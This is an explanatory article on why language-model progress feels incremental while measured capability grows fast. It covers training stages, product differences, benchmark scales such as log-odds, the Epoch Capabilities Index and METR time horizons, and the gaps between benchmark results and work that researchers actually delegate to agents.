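# Why language models seem to improve steadily, and why demonstrations predict that improvement poorly

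## How language models are trained, released and judged

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on examples. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sell access to such models as chatbots, as coding tools and as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The companies release new models every few weeks or months, and how fast the technology seems to improve varies considerably from one observer to another.

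People who use the models mostly see small upgrades. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to company figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Early testers were lukewarm, complaining of unproductive loops, tasks declared finished too soon and confusing answers, though OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). Google keeps a similar pace. It opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and presented Gemini 4 Neon eight days later (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Lovely (2025), in *Why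 AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, had already described a spreading feeling that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4 in March 2023.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Todd (2026) acknowledged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The best model then managed about five hours. Its successor, released in February, reached roughly twelve hours, though the estimate was noisy,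 with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, so unfamiliarity with the models is unlikely to explain the low forecast.

Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median predictions for 2025 with the results. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%, but the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The puzzle is therefore why people find each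 model a little better than the last, yet a year later the models do things that many well-informed observers had expected to take much longer.

### Pretraining, post-training and replacement

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of data. The pieces are called tokens and are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that did follow. The quantity it tries to reduce is the average penalty over N tokens:

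L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave the correct token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. The penalty at that position is 1.39 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it gave it one half. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and it repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. The model learns some grammar, some chemistry and some of the rules of chess without anyone programming them in, because each helps it predict text.

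After pretraining, a model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training, which is all later training, makes it useful. One part is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program or a judge scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote or rewrote, in place of text collected from people.

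Companies name the kinds of work that improve their models but publish little about how much each contributes. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended). In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI attributes better behaviour to changes ranging from what the pretraining data contains to how attempts are graded during reinforcement learning. A reader of Astra's answers sees only the combined effect of these changes, and so can't separate them or judge how much further any one of them could go.

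Once training ends, a model's weights stay the same. According to its entry in TrustList's software directory, GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge stops at 18 May 2026, six months before its release. A model can use what a conversation contains, and the software around it may save notes or fetch a web page, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

To improve the model itself, a developer has to make new weights. It can give an existing pretrained model more or better post-training, or it can pretrain a new model and then post-train that, which is slower and costs more. Google did the second with Gemini 4. It confirmed on 21 July 2026 that the pretraining run had started, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors two days later that the underlying model would be significantly larger, according to MindStudio, a software vendor's blog. Fourteen weeks after that confirmation,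 *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the result as Google's strongest model. Customers see either kind of replacement as a new name in a menu, and the version number may not show how much of the model is new.

### Models, products and unreleased models

Customers use a product that combines a model, the tools it can operate, and an allowance of computation for each answer. The software that connects the model to its tools and lets it work through many steps is called scaffolding, or a harness. Lovely credited better scaffolding with much of the progress that AI agents made at repairing software in 2024, and pointed out that it can make a system more capable without changing the underlying model.

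A model's answers also depend on how much computation it is allowed to use. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google sells the model with four "thinking levels". The same weights can give a more careful answer at one level than at another. Users can easily lose track of the setting. When Cotra reviewed the year's predictions in August with help from two models, one of them ran on its "Instant" setting for part of the conversation because of a payment problem, according to a footnote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

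Because of safeguards, the model that answers a question can be different from the one the user chose. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can pay to use Fable, while Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is available to organisations that apply for access. In most Claude applications, when Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, the product passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A biologist who is disappointed with Fable may therefore be judging it by answers that Opus 5 wrote.

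Todd names four drivers of recent progress: pretraining and reinforcement learning, which change the model's weights, and scaffolding and computation per answer, which change the product a company builds around the model. A user who notices an improvement usually cannot tell which of the four produced it.

The public cannot use some models at all. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview running internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it published the model's system card, a long document on its abilities and risks. The company had never before published a system card without putting the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of public notes on the card, gives both dates. *Behold Mythos!* described distribution as "strictly limited", and it stayed so until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, an updated version of the February model. Axios' *Anthropic releases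 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had judged existing safeguards insufficient for such a model less than three months earlier. For fifteen weeks, Anthropic's staff therefore had a class of model that ordinary customers could not try, and anyone who judged the state of the art from public products was at least fifteen weeks behind.

### Benchmarks and demonstrations

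A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* announces one called FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open as of August 2026, and they are stated in a form that a computer can check. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Another benchmark, SWE-bench, tests whether AI agents can repair real faults in popular open-source programs. Lovely reported in January 2025 that the top score on its verified version had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year. Because the tasks are fixed, a change in the score must come from the models, or from the tools and computation that the testers allow them.

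A capability demonstration is a published or witnessed example of a model succeeding or failing at a task, offered as evidence of what it can do. Anthropic's report that its newest model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours is a demonstration. So is a chatbot's failure to count the letters in "strawberry", which Lovely mentions. In each case somebody noticed a striking result and passed it on, but the audience does not learn how many other attempts were made or how they went.

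METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the February model that upset Cotra's forecast, illustrate how much a single demonstration can leave out. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Someone choosing what to film could therefore have recorded a real success on any of the 14, or a real failure on any of the 15 that the model did not solve reliably.

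The absence of a demonstration is also hard to interpret. By August 2026 Cotra could find no public example of an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, although every component of the job seemed within reach. Cotra left open whether agents were unable to do it or could do it only with more setup and computation than anyone would pay for for a party.

### The strongest public models in December 2026

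The strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic recommends another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for daily use. As a result, many users of these companies' products rarely work with the top model. The scores below come from Anthropic's comparison, which includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2.

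| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 65.5% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 58.7% | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial set (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 87.2% | 81.5% | 79.5% |
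| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | no score | 20.8% |

A company that publishes its own comparison chooses the rows, and a rival might have chosen different ones. This is less of a concern when comparing the first two columns, since both models are Anthropic's. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 5.8 points on operating a computer and by 23.4 points on freelance projects. Someone who used both versions only to operate a computer could reasonably have considered the update minor.

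### One output and the process behind it

An output is evidence about one model at one time, running in one product with a set amount of computation. The rate of improvement depends on the process that makes models, which includes the size of the training runs, the data, the scoring of attempts, and the people and machines working on the next version. A model that fails at a task today will keep failing under the same conditions because its weights are fixed, but this has no bearing on whether its successor will fail.

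*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) criticizes the economist's habit of reasoning from present abilities. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, revisited a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Even a forecaster who had studied the best systems of 2016 carefully would have missed all five by assuming more of the same. Erdil thinks people repeat this mistake whenever they picture future AI as today's chatbots, only cheaper and better.

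Erdil still grants that, for tasks models already do with some minimal competence, extrapolating from past results is often the more reliable way to predict the pace of improvement. This requires results from successive models on comparable tasks, and a scale on which the differences between those results are meaningful.

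## How fast models are improving, and why the answer depends on the scale

Whether improvement is steady depends on which steps are treated as equal, and this differs between the scales researchers use to compare successive models. The same results can show gradual improvement on one scale and very rapid improvement on another.

### Percentages and log-odds

A benchmark score must lie between 0% and 100%, and near either end it moves little even when a model changes a great deal. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a set of hard problems has doubled the number it solves, but the change barely shows on a chart that runs from 0 to 100. A rise from 10% to 12% looks just as large on the chart, though it increases the number solved by only a fifth.

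Log-odds correct for some of this. The odds of success are the ratio of successes to failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a success rate p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 2% has −3.89, and a score of 4% has −3.18. Going from 2% to 4% therefore adds 0.71 to the log-odds, more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%.

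| Change in score | Percentage points | Log-odds units |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

On this scale, halving a 4% failure rate counts the same as doubling a 2% success rate. Which matters more in practice depends on the job. Lewis (2026) gives two examples in *General capability*. An autopilot may be useless until it is nearly perfect, but a system that attempts scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded.

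The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has risen across almost the whole scale. It was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The gains from 5% to 50% and from 50% to 97.6% are about the same size in percentage points, but in log-odds they are 2.94 and 3.71 units. The total of 6.65 units is more than eight times the gain from 10% to 20%.

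That total is less exact than it looks. It would have been 6.02 if Astra had scored two points lower, and a perfect score would have made it infinite. Epoch also revised the tier between the two dates, so the two scores come from different sets of problems. Removing faulty problems can raise every model's score by a few points, though it could hardly explain a rise of more than 90. A bigger difficulty is that the tier is no longer useful for comparing new models, because Astra's successors can gain at most 2.4 points on it, however much better they are.

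### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch gets round saturation by combining many benchmarks of differing difficulty into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the form that Lewis gives, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

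C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns log-odds back into a success rate. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, and its score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% as its ability rises above the difficulty, or towards 0% as it falls below. The benchmark's discrimination, α, sets how steep the curve is. A benchmark with a high α separates models of nearly equal ability sharply, but only over a narrow range of abilities. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% has an ability two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% has an ability one unit below it, so the models are three units apart.

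Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so Epoch estimates them by finding the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce a table of published scores. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the table, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Epoch can still compare two models that never took the same test, through other models and benchmarks that link them.

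The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it changed the scale. A model at 150 therefore isn't necessarily 15% more capable than a model at 130. Differences between scores are more meaningful, but they depend on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same S shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis points out that other shapes can fit the benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently, although the broad trend would look much the same.

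### Time horizons

METR expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has each AI agent attempt them and fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, a procedure it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is:

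P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula again, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so METR solves β × (ln h − ln t) = 1.39 for t. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86. Its 80% horizon is then two hours, and it succeeds on about a fifth of the tasks that take a person 50 hours. Another agent could have the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve, which means that task length predicts its success less well. If its β were 0.5, its 80% horizon would be 37 minutes.

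An agent with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task. METR's figures describe METR's own tasks, so they don't show that the agent can do every ten-hour job.

The estimates are least reliable for the best models. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only about a sixth of its tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR 2026). Planned Obsolescence attributes the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to the small number of long tasks and to a test suite that the model had nearly saturated. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and it had few such tasks for Opus 4.6.

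### One set of results, two shapes

On a chart of ECI against release date, the best models lie near a straight line, which suggests steady improvement. But on a chart of time horizons, many of the same models lie on a curve that bends steeply upwards, which suggests that improvement is accelerating rapidly.

Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same chart with the vertical axis stretched. When Lewis replaced each model's horizon with the percentage of METR's tasks it had completed, the steep curve flattened into a nearly straight line that became somewhat steeper around 2024. The horizon roughly doubled with each additional six percentage points. So if models gain about the same number of points each year, their horizons double at regular intervals, and a chart in hours curves upwards even though the yearly gain in points stays the same.

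The reason may have more to do with people than with AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for that person. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since completion times look evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and a more able person is faster by some multiple. METR similarly found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a particular sort of person, and someone ten times as fast might need only twelve minutes.

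Lewis also tests the hours scale by treating each additional minute as an equal step in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, which would lead to the odd conclusion that a single update was a greater advance than the entire history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis grants that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its estimate was very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the same update was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all earlier progress at both success rates, and those estimates are firmer. The jump to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd.

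Hours do have the advantage that employers pay for them. An agent that can take on week-long projects could be worth many times as much as one that can only take on errands, even if the difference in underlying ability is small. Lewis accepts part of this argument but thinks horizons are only loosely linked to usefulness. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies found that models' effect on software engineers' speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

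Equal steps on a logarithmic time axis are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes, then rises almost as METR assumed. An agent therefore needs far less improvement to get from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

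Lewis thinks that neither axis, including the ECI, is a uniquely correct measure of "AI capability". Both put models in roughly the right order but don't establish how far apart they are. Stretching an axis doesn't change the number of months between the first model that could do a certain job and the first that could do a harder one. It also doesn't change a forecast of when a future model will reach a given level, provided that the forecaster redraws the trend to match the new scale. But the choice of scale does affect whether people describe progress as linear or exponential, and whether they call a particular release big or small.

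### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of improvement had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems for which models write code. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to all the results at once, because a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly.

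Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Epoch could not settle on an exact rate, since several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well. It also could not isolate the cause, because companies were increasing both reinforcement learning and the computation used per answer in the same few months.

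WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. Epoch warns against generalizing from the other three measures because they focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and programs can check the answers.

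Lewis offers another explanation for the 2024 change, attributing it to the tasks used to measure progress. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and the trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short ones and start on the longer ones. Longer tasks should show larger differences between models. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it completes the task 61% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look like faster improvement once the long tasks begin to dominate the score.

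The ECI may have a similar fault. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models do best. WeirdML separates models less sharply than most benchmarks, so its straight line is as consistent with this explanation as with Epoch's. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but it is still a good reason not to count the ECI and the time horizon as two independent confirmations of the same acceleration, since both switched to harder reasoning tasks around the time models learned to reason.

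METR's estimates of the pace have also risen. In its original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, used far longer tasks than the old suite. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 when it doubles every seven months.

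The rate of improvement is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where it rests on one or two people or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

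If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, which would distort the measured rate of improvement. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without data that METR holds. Fithian's flat stretch is unlikely to explain the recent pace, because it lies between two and 30 minutes and the best models already had horizons of several hours before 2026.

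### Tasks that call for judgment

The November update also included tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR staff who do this job found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

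These results matter for how widely the 3.6-month figure applies. Reinforcement learning has quickly made models better at programming and mathematics because a program can check each attempt. A choice of research direction is harder to check, since it may take months to find out whether it was good, and people may disagree even then. An agent that can finish a week of well-specified programming may still be poor at choosing what to work on.

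We can learn much less from them about how fast judgment is improving. A score of zero has no finite value in log-odds, and it doesn't distinguish a design that was nearly useful from a hopeless one. The philosophical task is more informative because it leaves a gap between models and people that METR can measure again with later models.

### Work that researchers delegate

Agents' success on tasks that people actually give them is another check on the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks that its staff gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is a gain of 1.05 log-odds units in seven months, somewhat more than a rise from 10% to 20%.

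Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. That gap is 2.42 log-odds units, more than twice the overall gain between March and October. Two OpenAI researchers with different jobs could therefore differ in their estimates of the agents' ability by more than the agents improved in those seven months.

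A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark results greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam compared 80% horizons for the same models and found that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

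The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer comparisons than the larger ones, which compare September's best model with the models that staff were using. Naam attributes the gap to how people make benchmarks. A test that a program can score needs a clear goal and endpoint, which much real work lacks. Naam does not fault the evaluators, who had little data from real work until recently, and credits METR with trying to correct the problem.

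The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are reconstructed from the models' ECI scores, not measured by METR. Naam's addendum discusses the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this purpose. The scores track the logarithm of the horizon fairly well but not exactly, and because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the conversion multiplies the horizon in hours. Even so, an error would have to be far larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found in METR's own horizons to produce a 33-fold gap.

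Naam also notes that some delegated tasks may be impossible, because a researcher asks for something that cannot work or leaves out information that the agent needs. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. They can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier example succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks and on 80% of two-hour tasks. If 15% of the tasks it receives were impossible, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. The log-odds of 94% are twice those of 80%, so its 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 24 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall only from ten hours to about six and a half. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

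This would produce the pattern in OpenAI's results. The agent completes almost half of its two-to-four-hour tasks but fails on a fifth of its 12-minute ones. This very flat success curve suggests that many of its failures have little to do with the length of the task. Impossible requests could explain them, but so could ordinary unreliability, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

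Part of the gap may also come from whose time sets the scale. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and experiments, while METR's hired testers are new to each task. If the tenfold difference that METR found between its engineers and its testers applied at OpenAI, a job that takes a researcher 12 minutes would count as a two-hour task on METR's scale. That factor of ten, combined with a factor of five from impossible requests, would be more than enough to produce Naam's 33, though neither number comes from OpenAI's tasks. Naam's practical point would still hold, because vague requests and unfamiliar code are part of real work, and a manager who relied on a benchmark horizon to decide how long a job to hand over would often be disappointed.

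Naam's addendum also raises the objection that Anthropic's agents may be better at such work than its competitors' agents. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, for uncertain reasons (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

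Naam's claim about the pace of improvement matters more than the size of the gap, because a constant factor, such as insiders being ten times as fast, would not change the doubling time. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, so the gap is widening. Four months is a short period to base this on, and OpenAI's other figures support it less clearly. If β is 0.86, as before, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of fixed length means that the 50% horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months. That is a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's rate. If the curve is steeper, with a β of 1.5, the horizon doubled only once in that time. Success rates for a single band of task lengths can't show how steep the curve is.

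OpenAI warns that its researchers changed what they delegated over the period. A shift towards work that agents do well would raise the average success rate even if the agents had not improved. If the share of tasks with a 79% success rate went from 20% to 40%, and all the others stayed at 25%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47%. But people who come to trust an agent also tend to give it harder work, which can make the average understate the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but tasks that can be fixed in advance and scored by a program are the tidy kind that Naam objects to. OpenAI could better measure the improvement by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, including untidy ones, and giving them to each new model.

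## Why each new release feels like a modest step

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, much of the press took it as a sign that AI had stalled. New Scientist wrote of "modest gains", the New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether it was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected these verdicts and argued that critics were wrong to compare GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. Frequent releases are one of several reasons a large advance can look small, and some of the others would apply even if companies released a model only every two years.

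### GPT-5 and the models before it

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Obsolete gives the horizons as nine seconds for GPT-3, about five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. By this measure progress had not slowed, because the smaller multiple took less time. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, so the horizon doubled about every 6.6 months. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled about every 6.2 months.

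The difference was the number of models released in between. The original ChatGPT of late 2022 ran on GPT-3.5, which had a horizon of 36 seconds, so people who moved from it to GPT-4 in March 2023 saw the horizon grow more than eightfold within a few months. OpenAI then released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 before GPT-5. If the 25-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were split into six equal steps, each would multiply the horizon by about 1.7. Someone who also switched to Anthropic's or Google's models whenever one of them took the lead would have changed models a dozen times, and each step would have multiplied the horizon by only about 1.3.

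Suppose GPT-4 completed a job half the time, and the success curve is as steep as in the earlier examples (a β of 0.86). The whole 25-fold gain would raise the success rate from 50% to 94%. A single 1.7-fold step would raise it to 61%, or about six successes in ten attempts instead of five.

The steps between releases were unequal. The newsletter Understanding AI describes o1 as a dramatic improvement and GPT-4.5 as a disappointment, and says OpenAI should probably have given o1 the name GPT-5. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each done something no earlier language model could, so the name GPT-5 created expectations that a model could not meet merely by leading the field. Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from those expectations, and some came from its badly run launch. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and technical faults and mislabelled charts took up much of the early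 discussion.

Forecasters who were following the trend were less disappointed. Wildeford's *GPT-5* called the model both incremental and almost exactly what past results implied. An extrapolation had put its time horizon at two hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* also found a solid step on the trend line, not a step change, and said progress felt slow because releases had become so frequent that each one was smaller. Understanding AI was more doubtful, seeing no big jump in the six months before GPT-5 and suggesting that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns. METR's later results, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, don't support that suggestion.

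How large a step GPT-5 seemed also depended on the benchmark. When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which benchmarks showed a smaller leap, the reporter named MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a programming test. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86%, which left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain. SWE-bench Verified left much more room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of its problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%. But Wildeford notes that in Epoch's own testing on the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1, a model from one of OpenAI's competitors. Both comparisons are fair, and a customer choosing a model that month had good reason to care only about the one with Claude, but that comparison doesn't measure how fast models were improving.

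Epoch's chart of benchmark gains has a weakness, because Epoch looked for tests that people were discussing in each period and that the older model had found hard. Such tests tend to show a large gain in any period. METR's time horizons are better evidence because their scale covers all three generations.

### Questions that models already answered well

Many requests leave little room for improvement. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress*, observes that the best models already give near-perfect answers to a wide range of queries. A model that correctly counts the r's in "strawberry" today can't give a more accurate count in ten years. Other questions, such as the meaning of life, are too vague for answers to improve much. Hard problems in mathematics and the biosciences do leave room, but Cowen expects progress there to take years to reach ordinary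 people because clinical trials and drug approvals are slow.

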